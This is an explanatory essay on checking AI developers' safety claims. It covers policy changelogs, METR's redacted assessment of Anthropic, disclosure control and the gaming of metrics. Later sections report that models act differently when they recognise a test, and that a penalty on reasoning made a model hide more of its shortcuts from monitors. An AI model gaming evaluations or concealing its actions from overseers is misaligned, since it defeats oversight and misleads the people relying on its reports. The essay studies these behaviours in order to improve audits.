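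Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy's largest revision. Zhu found 86 material changes in it, 58 of them silent by the strict standard, despite more than 14,000 words of explanation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic to recording differences between versions in a changelog, but the entry for 3.0 only calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement by Anthropic (2026). A redline of a complete rewrite would mostly show one document crossed out and another inserted, so a table matching each old commitment to its replacement would be more useful.

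The changelog for version 3.4 is much better. It has five numbered items, one of which discloses a weakened commitment in a single sentence. Full Risk Reports, Anthropic's periodic assessments of its models, now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why readers need this detail. In February 2026 it referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April the company specified the rate of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would make the gain 81-fold. If doubled productivity doubled only the rate of algorithmic progress, the gain would be 27-fold, far short of the threshold.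 On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) called the April change a minor update that did not significantly change the substance, but the changelog refers to "some substantive changes".

In July Anthropic reworded the threshold again to make clear that progress must actually speed up, not just be faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives this change its own subsection, so people who read the results also learn about it.

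On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) quotes the company's explanation in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*: the decision rested on what it expects from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The July wording allows this because it covers progress that Anthropic can "observe or expect". The decision matters in practice because a heavily redacted Risk Report on models past this threshold must go to an outside reviewer.

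Whenever Anthropic rewords a threshold, it could report whether its current models would cross it under the old definition and under the new one. Holt's objection about the 1979 rules hardly applies here, because Anthropic still has the models and the old text. The comparison would involve judgement, but it would show whether the rewording had delayed the decision.

Readers need the old text to check what changed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of completed or changed safety goals. But Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of the separate framework it uses for legal compliance, so outsiders can't check that document's changelog. Meta replaced its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number, and the new file no longer covered models that match the most advanced ones without exceeding them. Zhu could detect this because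 the Internet Archive had kept the earlier file.

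## Who should see the records behind the figures?

Zhu could compare old and new safety frameworks because developers had published both. Outsiders can't do the same with most test transcripts, user conversations or internal research data, because developers keep them private. Statistical agencies also hold records they can't simply publish, because they promise respondents confidentiality. Instead, they give different people different amounts of detail.

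### From public files to secure rooms

Every month the Census Bureau publishes a file of individual answers from the household survey behind the US unemployment rate, and anyone can download it. The bureau removes names and addresses, does not identify small areas and caps very high earnings, because a reader might otherwise recognise someone such as the only surgeon in a small town.

Licensed files contain more detail. To get one, a user typically registers, describes the planned research and accepts legal conditions, including a ban on trying to identify anyone. The most detailed records stay on secure computers, where researchers work on them in a secure centre or through a controlled remote connection.

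Many agencies decide on access with the Five Safes, a test that staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics devised in the early 2000s:

- Safe projects: is this a lawful and worthwhile use of the data?
- Safe people: do the researchers have the skills and the legal obligations to use it properly?
- Safe settings: does the place of work prevent copying and unauthorised access?
- Safe data: how easily could someone identify a person or firm in the records?
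- Safe outputs: do the results that leave the facility reveal anything confidential?

When an agency releases a public file, it controls neither the users nor their computers, so it must rely entirely on making the data safe. In a secure facility it controls both, so it can leave the records detailed.

Suppose an economist wants to know whether people who lose their jobs in former mining towns find work as quickly as people elsewhere. The public file doesn't identify small towns, so the economist applies to SecureLab, the UK Data Service's secure facility. To get the accreditation the law requires, the economist must have a suitable degree or several years of research experience, take a course on handling confidential data and pass a test. The project needs approval too, so the application explains which records the economist needs, why less detailed ones won't do and how the public will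 benefit. The economist's university also signs an agreement.

After approval, the economist connects to SecureLab from an approved location and can analyse the records but can't download them. To take out a table, the economist submits it to SecureLab's staff, who check whether it could identify anyone. They might refuse a cell that covers fewer than ten people and suggest combining the figures for two towns. They don't consider whether the finding would embarrass the government. Someone who unlawfully discloses personal information from the records can go to prison for up to two years.

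### How a table gives away a secret

Checking outputs is one form of disclosure control, the set of methods that stop published figures from revealing confidential facts about a person or firm. Leaving out the sensitive number is often not enough. Suppose a regulator reports that three AI firms had 24 incidents in total, with 12 at firm A and 7 at firm B, and withholds the number for firm C. Any reader can work out that firm C had 24 − 12 − 7 = 5.

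The regulator therefore has to withhold a second number. If it also leaves out firm B's 7, the public learns only that B and C had 12 incidents between them. But firm B knows its own number, so it can still work out that C had 5.

Publishing only the total is safer, though firm B can subtract its own 7 and learn that A had at most 17. That is 42% above A's true number, which many agencies would consider vague enough. Under the p% rule, an agency withholds a total T if

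T − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

x₁ is the largest firm's number and x₂ is the second largest's. The left side is the sum of all the other firms' numbers, which is also how far off the second firm would be if it estimated the largest firm's number by subtracting its own from the total. With p at 10, the total of 24 passes, because 5 is more than 10% of 12. If the three firms had 90, 8 and 2 incidents, the second firm would subtract 8 from 100 and estimate 92 for the largest, which is only 2% too high, so the agency would withhold that total. An older, cruder dominance rule gives the same result. It withholds a total if the largest one or two firms account for more than a set share of it, such as 85%.

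In an industry with thousands of firms, such as baking, these rules rarely matter. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and one or two of them probably dominate on many measures. Splitting a total by month or type of harm leaves even fewer firms in each cell. If a cell covers only two firms, each can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's. An agency that applied the usual rules to frontier AI would therefore withhold most of the useful tables.

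It isn't clear that the same confidentiality rules should apply to AI developers. Statistical agencies keep firms' answers confidential partly because firms answer more honestly when nobody can use the answers against them. The public loses little by not knowing how much flour one bakery bought, but it has good reason to want to know which developer had the incidents. A regulator that wants to name companies should tell them so before collecting the figures, since it can't fairly promise confidentiality and then publish names.

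### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to the published figures. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

When ε is small, every result is almost as likely with a person's record as without it, so nobody can learn much about that person from the result.

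One person changes a count of people by at most 1, so an agency can satisfy the definition of ε-differential privacy by adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε, which has the density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|). If the true count changes by 1, the density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

The noise is larger than t, in either direction, with probability e^(−εt), so 95% of the time it stays within about 3/ε. With ε = 0.5, this means within about 6:

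| True count | Published value, 95% of the time | Noise relative to the count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 to 9 | up to 200% |
| 3,000 | 2,994 to 3,006 | up to 0.2% |

A developer could use this method to publish how many users triggered a common safeguard, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it would be useless for publishing how many users got real help with a biological weapon. If the true count were 3, the published figure would be negative about 11% of the time, and readers couldn't confidently tell that the true count wasn't zero. The public most needs figures on the most serious harms, but these tend to have the smallest counts, for which the method works worst.

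Counting conversations needs more noise than counting users. If one user can have 500 conversations, the noise has to be 500 times larger to hide that user's contribution. Hiding a whole company's contribution to an industry total would take so much noise that the total would be meaningless. The protection also weakens with each release, because the values of ε add up. Ten releases at ε = 0.5 give a combined ε of 5, which allows one contributor's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 148.

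The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 US census, and many data users objected. The bureau had tested its older protections by reconstructing individual records from the 2010 tables and matching them to commercial files. It correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. In a 2022 paper, the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper pointed out that this experiment had no control group. They simulated random guessing and found that most of the bureau's matches between reconstructed and real records would have happened by chance.

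In 2023, a team led by John Abowd, formerly the bureau's chief scientist, responded with results for people whose race or ethnicity differs from that of most of their neighbours. Guessing works badly for these people, but the team could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million of them with 95% accuracy. Ruggles and Van Riper were right that a baseline was missing, but the later result is harder to dismiss because the people who stand out are those who most need protection.

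The dispute was also about accuracy. Alabama sued in 2021, partly because it expected the noise to distort the figures it needed to draw electoral districts, but a federal court declined to block the method. After complaints about its trial data, the bureau settled on an ε of about 17 for the redistricting tables that count people. At that value e^ε is more than 20 million, so the formal privacy guarantee is very weak, although the noise in very small areas may still protect people in practice. The bureau published its ε, so both sides could at least debate the same value.

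### Four reasons for keeping AI records secret

AI developers have four main reasons for keeping records secret: user privacy, trade secrets, dangerous content, and the need to keep tests unseen. These reasons apply to different records, so no single access rule would suit all of them.

| Record | Main reasons for secrecy | Possible access |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Keeping tests unseen, dangerous content | Public examples, with the full set for evaluators |
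| Transcripts of tests | Dangerous content, trade secrets, keeping tests unseen | Public for harmless tests, licensed or secure for the rest |
| User conversations | User privacy, customers' trade secrets | Public counts with disclosure control, and records only in a secure facility |
| Internal research data | Trade secrets | Evaluators on site, with publication after a delay |

User privacy is the reason for restricting access to records that statistical methods address best, but removing names from conversations is not enough to protect it. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Within days, The New York Times identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they type into a search box. Anthropic's Clio, a system the company described in 2024, has a model summarise conversations,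 groups the summaries by topic and drops groups with too few users, much as a statistical agency applies a minimum cell size to its tables.

Removing the user's name from a transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent doesn't make the transcript any safer. The developer can restrict only the text and still publish the score, the severity and the grader's decision. Keeping tests secret prevents developers from training models on the answers, but this reason for secrecy no longer applies once the developer retires the test.

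Trade secrets are the hardest to protect with statistical methods. Agencies protect individual records by publishing only totals, but for a developer the total can itself be the secret. A competitor would learn little from the log of one training run, but a lot from a reliable estimate of how quickly a company's algorithms are improving. Publishing a wide range instead of the exact figure might help, though the competitor would still learn something.

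These reasons also expire at different times, and a developer that marks something only as "confidential" hides which one applies. A short label giving the reason for each redaction would let readers judge whether that reason was plausible and when it should expire.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on AI benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team did not ask to try the unreleased models, Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests.

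METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

The assessment opens with a redaction summary. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions, but it says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

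METR also included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items, which appear below with some of the evidence METR published.

| Evidence | What readers get |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | Growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways to analyse the index | Estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times |
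| The same index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Informal staff polls | People felt about 12 times faster at their own work |
| Key intermediate measures | Withheld |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Withheld |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Withheld |

METR's access did reveal uncertainty that readers of the public documents would have missed. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public version therefore gave readers an estimate without its margin of error, which extended past the company's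 threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement even though it couldn't publish all the evidence for it.

The redaction summary also improved on METR's earlier practice. Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR acknowledged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

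### Access terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR did most of this work before Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October. Under these terms, METR's team became embedded assessors, evaluators who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators are meant to see that material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace.

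A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. The first three evaluate AI systems, and Goodfire studies how those systems work internally.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
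| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Openness about limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether they affect its findings | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting a different promise, the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds that claim plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

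Narrow access can be appropriate. Under the Five Safes, researchers get only the records their project needs, so an economist studying mining towns isn't entitled to everyone's tax returns. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce may be able to complete that review with just the tests, their results and a good sample of transcripts.

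Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses the much broader question of whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors during training, testing or use inside the company. It describes a four-month project by six people to find out. Apollo had already argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model miss risks that arise earlier, and that evaluators need the same access as an employee.

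If Apollo finds nothing, the meaning of that result will depend on how much access it had. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 300 randomly chosen transcripts would put the rate below about 1%, but only among the records Apollo could choose from. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo's right to describe those limits is therefore valuable, since readers might otherwise take "we found nothing" to cover the whole company.

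Security is a good reason to keep the work on a developer's premises. In March, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near misses. An evaluator that kept copies of several developers' secrets would be an even more attractive target.

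The bigger difference from SecureLab is that Anthropic and OpenAI decide what to redact from studies of themselves, whereas SecureLab's outputs are checked by staff who apply known rules and have no stake in the results. The economist Julia Lane, in *America's Workforce Desperately Needs a Data Overhaul*, proposes an independent centre that would hold data on AI and jobs securely. A similar body could be useful without holding developers' secrets, because its staff could work on site and rule on disputed redactions using criteria published in advance.

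### What can readers still check?

The business committee of the UK House of Commons asked for METR's full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

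In a reply under the same title, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a committee that would read it in confidence. Statistical practice supports this argument, since agencies have several levels of access between publishing a record and withholding it entirely. Members of Parliament would probably need a secure room and an adviser who understands training data to learn much from the full version.

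Ordinary readers can still check part of the argument. The benchmark evidence is the most open, and sceptics can use METR's published alternatives to examine it. For example, the estimate of 1.4 times for all developers' models could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow or that its earlier scores were too low. Outsiders can also test models after release to check the scores.

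They can't do this for the models that Anthropic keeps internal, and those models matter a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Scores for internal models make that view much harder to defend. Mowshowitz also notes that one of METR's central conclusions is that no bottleneck to further acceleration has been observed, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Readers have almost no way to check that conclusion, though it may matter more for the future than the factor of two.

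METR's estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration is also a subjective judgement. METR acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. This is a useful standard, and the November assessment doesn't meet it, as METR more or less admits. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team was not unanimous about the main estimate. An honest evaluator's word is enough to establish a simple fact, such as whether a test took place, but a second opinion is much more valuable when the evidence is ambiguous, and the redactions prevent most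 people from giving one.

Cotra recognises that perfect openness isn't possible. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. In a case like Anthropic's, a second evaluator could examine the same confidential evidence and publish a separate estimate. If the two estimates agreed, readers would have more reason to trust the result, even without seeing the evidence.

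Readers also benefit from knowing what an evaluator planned to examine. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, partway through METR's work and before METR had reached a conclusion. Because readers know about the planned check, they know the question is still open, and a parliamentary committee or another evaluator can ask it again.

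Some of the missing evidence could be published later. The US opens individual census records to the public after 72 years, when the answers can embarrass few living people. Secrets about training methods probably lose most of their commercial value within a few years. Anthropic could deposit the full assessment with a third party now and agree on a date for its release. Readers could then judge whether METR had interpreted the evidence well and whether the redacted parts had really been sensitive.

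## How are published measures gamed, and what limits it?

The records that let outsiders check a figure can also help a developer make that figure look better. If an evaluator publishes all its test questions so that critics can look for bad ones, developers can also train on them. Economists and social scientists described this kind of problem long before anyone tested a language model.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

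In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. That year the economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark appears in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a paper on Britain's troubled experience with the monetary system it adopted in 1971. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

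Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that his law was a half-joke based on limited observation. He adds, as the popular version does not, that authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may ignore manipulation by the people they regulate.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a broader conclusion at about the same time. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors based on pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on it, which ruined the test as a measure and made the teaching worse. Campbell also noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more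 than the vote counts, although elections had far more safeguards. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while little had depended on the census.

People use "gaming" to mean at least three things. A school can raise its test scores without teaching its pupils any more, a police force can leave crimes out of its records, and a drug company can run five trials and publish only the best one. Only the police force has kept a false record, and none of the three necessarily meant to deceive anyone. AI developers can likewise raise a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, misrecord results, or choose which results to publish. A defence against one of these often does nothing about the others.

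### Police-recorded crime in England and Wales

Police forces in England and Wales record crimes under national rules, and the ONS publishes the totals. For years many forces had numerical targets for reducing crime, which officers could help to meet by leaving crimes unrecorded as well as by preventing them. According to UK Parliament's *Why we can’t rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014), a Commons committee concluded that targets gave officers perverse incentives to misrecord crime. The committee's inquiry began with a whistleblower, London constable James Patrick.

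Statisticians had reason to suspect the police figures because they had a second source, the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a random sample of households what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014) reported that the survey and the police figures had been diverging for a decade. Sir Andrew Dilnot, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, told the Public Administration Select Committee that officials had also raised concerns about the lack of regular audits since 2007–08. In January 2014, the authority withdrew the National Statistics designation, a quality mark, from the police figures. It set 16 requirements for getting the designation back, according to *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (Pullinger, 2015).

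At that point nobody knew how many crimes were missing. The police inspectorate, HMIC, checked whether reported crimes appeared in the records of all 43 forces. *Crime Recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014) estimated that police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 cancellations of recorded crimes and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 for rape. But police had classified 96% of recorded crimes correctly, so they were mostly leaving crimes out rather than downgrading them.

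It is less clear how much of this was due to targets. HMIC looked for hard evidence of dishonest manipulation and found relatively little. Several forces accepted that performance pressure had distorted their recording in the past. Many staff made allegations in a survey, but none produced firm evidence. The inspectorate mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. That explanation is probably right but incomplete, because a force that benefits from low numbers has little reason to train its officers to record more.

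Recording has improved a lot since then. The first two columns below come from *How effectively do the police record crime?* by HMICFRS, the current name of the same inspectorate. The last column shows how much recorded crime would have risen if people had reported the same number of crimes in both periods.

| | Share recorded, 2014 | Share recorded, 2023–25 | Rise due to better recording |
|---|---|---|---|
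| All crime | 80.5% | 94.8% | 18% |
| Violent crime | 66.9% | 93.6% | 40% |
| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 95.9% | 29% |

Correcting the crime figures made crime look worse. Similarly, a developer that improved its grader would catch more harmful answers, which would make its model look less safe.

Inspections seem to have driven much of the improvement. In 2015 the chief inspector told chief constables that future inspections of crime recording would be unannounced, according to Police Professional's *Sir Thomas Winsor* (2015). The inspectorate then graded every force, using samples large enough for a separate estimate of each. HMICFRS's *Crime data integrity programme (crime recording inspections)* lists 55 inspections and follow-up reviews before this work became part of regular police inspections.

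The inspection grade then became a target. *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2024) reports that police forces and others described an attitude of "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us". HMICFRS now estimates that 2.3% of recorded crimes should not be in the records. That error is small compared with the gain from finding most of the missing 19%, but it means that auditors have to count wrongly recorded crimes as well as missed ones.

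The police figures still haven't regained their quality mark, now called accreditation. *Crime in England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, July 2026) labels the survey figures as accredited and the police figures only as official statistics. The regulator made ten recommendations to address before any reassessment, and the Office for National Statistics published a plan for them in February 2025.

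The *OSR statement on statistics from the Crime Survey for England and Wales* explains that the Office for Statistics Regulation suspended the survey's accreditation in July 2022, partly because fewer people were responding, and restored it in 2024. The survey can't measure homicide or crimes against businesses, and it captures knife crime poorly, so police records are the better source for these crimes despite their history.

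### Better scores from the same model

The simplest way to improve an AI score without improving the model is to train on the test. METR keeps most of its time-horizon tasks private, but 34 of the 228 are public, with a request not to train on them. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% time horizons changed by 5–10%, and some went up, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

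METR doesn't think that training on the public tasks caused this drop, although such training could produce one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the tasks that mattered. Almost all of those came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that involve optimising something. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Opus 4.6 also does well on optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

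The comparison can't settle the question because all five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public, so removing the public tasks removes a whole type of task that Opus 4.6 is good at. A gap would be easier to interpret if METR had chosen at random which tasks of each type to publish, but it would still have to be large. With 34 public and 194 private tasks and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, so only a gap of at least roughly 18 points would be distinguishable from chance.

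A developer can also train on the same topics without ever seeing the questions. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. One more success there adds 7 percentage points to the success rate. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and many in that range were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, so a company could buy or generate more practice of that kind. The post does not accuse anyone of aiming at METR's chart, since developers have commercial reasons to train those skills anyway. Whatever the motive, such training makes the horizon a poorer guide to how models do at other work. METR expanded the suite in January 2026, so the count of 14 is out of date, but developers can still train on known topics.

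Safety and alignment tests have the further problem that a model may recognise them. In the best-known case from another industry, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model can do this without being programmed to. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published causal evidence, drawn from models' written reasoning, that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they did not.

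This is still a problem in 2026, as OpenAI acknowledged in its caution about GPT-6 Astra. Cotra wrote in September that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment tests. A bigger test of the same kind doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

### A penalty on the record

Developers and evaluators often read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem, for signs of misconduct. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%. Anyone who counted only those would have reported a large improvement, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them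 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The accident resembles what happened with police-recorded crime. A target for recorded crime gives officers a reason to prevent crimes but also a reason not to record them. Similarly, a penalty on a model's reasoning affects both what the model does and what it writes about its actions. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The company could calculate the share of unmentioned shortcuts only because it could detect shortcuts without relying on the model to mention them. A monitor that relied on the reasoning alone would have missed the change.

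People can misrecord test results too, for example by dismissing an embarrassing run as a technical fault. There is little public evidence that developers do this with safety tests. That isn't very reassuring, because the evidence on police recording was also mostly anecdotal until inspectors checked the records.

### Publishing the best of several results

The clearest evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

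Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points above the true value on average, by luck. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this kind of effect "regressional": selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If some versions really are better, part of the lead is real, and choosing the best is ordinary product development. Collecting fresh votes for the chosen version removes the part due to luck.

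In the same month, Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on the leaderboard with an experimental version tuned to appeal to human voters. The released version later ranked around 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer and announced a change to their policies. They also disputed parts of the paper by Singh and colleagues. The count of 27 is therefore evidence of what companies could do under the rules of early 2025, which have since changed, not of what they do now.

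The same selection can happen inside a company, where outsiders have no leaderboard data to analyse. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 3% of harmful requests, and its developer tests it on five separate sets of 1,000 such requests. If the developer publishes only the lowest rate, it will report about 2.4% on average. Choosing among different tests, or leaving out a whole topic, could distort the published rate much more.

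### How well do the defences work?

Hidden test questions are the standard protection against training on the test. But an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API sends every question to the developer's servers, and must rely on a promise that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them. Even if the questions stay hidden, developers can train on topics they know will be tested, models may recognize that they are being tested, and developers can publish only favorable results. Replacing some of the questions at each release limits the damage from leaks, though the new ones may be harder or easier. Keeping most of the old questions each time gives statisticians the overlap they need to adjust for differences in difficulty.

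A second, independent measure can catch more kinds of gaming, including unanticipated ones. The crime survey worked because the people answering it had no stake in police targets. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably a harm rate from a random sample of real conversations, drawn and graded by someone outside the developer. Real conversations contain no test for a model to recognise, although it could still mistake one for a test. Measuring rare harms would require very large samples. The crime survey has this problem with knife crime, because it finds too few victims to measure it reliably.

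A gap between two measures shows that something is wrong, but not what. In its 2024 review, the Office for Statistics Regulation noted that the survey and the police figures had diverged further, for reasons that were unclear at the time. People can also take a long time to act on a gap. The earlier divergence had lasted about a decade by the time the police figures lost their quality mark, whereas an AI model may be on the market for less than a year.

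Audits can find the cause, and even a small one can detect a common fault. If 19% of reports are missing from the records, a random check of 20 reports has a 98.5% chance of finding at least one missing report. If only 1% are missing, the auditor needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance. Inspectors found crimes missing from the records because they started with what people had reported. An AI auditor who started with a developer's table of results would never find omitted runs, so the auditor should start with the server logs that record every use of the model and check which runs reached the table. Embedded assessors could do this if their terms allowed it. Arriving unannounced stops a company from tidying up its records first, though this matters less if the logs are automatic and nobody can edit them.

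Registering a plan in advance is the main defence against choosing which results to report after seeing them. Before running a test, the developer would register the test version, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the figures it will publish. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but worse treatments are unlikely to explain it.

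A developer could still run the test privately before it registers the plan, so registration works best with an audit of the logs. Registration also can't help with a model that recognises the test. Comparing test results with real use is the most promising of these defences against that problem.

### Publishing enough to audit but not enough to game

*How to game the METR plot* could count the 14 tasks only because METR had published their lengths, and it credits METR for publishing them. The published task descriptions could help a developer choose what to train on, but they also showed how narrow the tasks were. If METR had published neither the lengths nor the descriptions, its measure would have been harder to game, but outsiders would have overrated it.

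Some details are much more useful to critics than to anyone gaming the test. Knowing that only 14 tasks take between one and four hours doesn't help a developer pass them. Evaluators can therefore publish the number of tasks, their lengths, the success rates and the scoring method immediately, and hold back the questions and detailed descriptions. Critics still can't check the quality of the hidden questions, though poor questions are often the problem.

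Delayed release deals with part of this. Suppose an evaluator has 400 questions, and every six months it publishes the oldest 100 and writes 100 new ones. Each question stays hidden for two years, and consecutive editions share three quarters of their questions. Outsiders can eventually inspect every question, find ambiguous ones and recalculate old scores. To prove that it hasn't swapped any questions in the meantime, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the file on the first day. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute once the file is public, and it would be different if a single character had changed.

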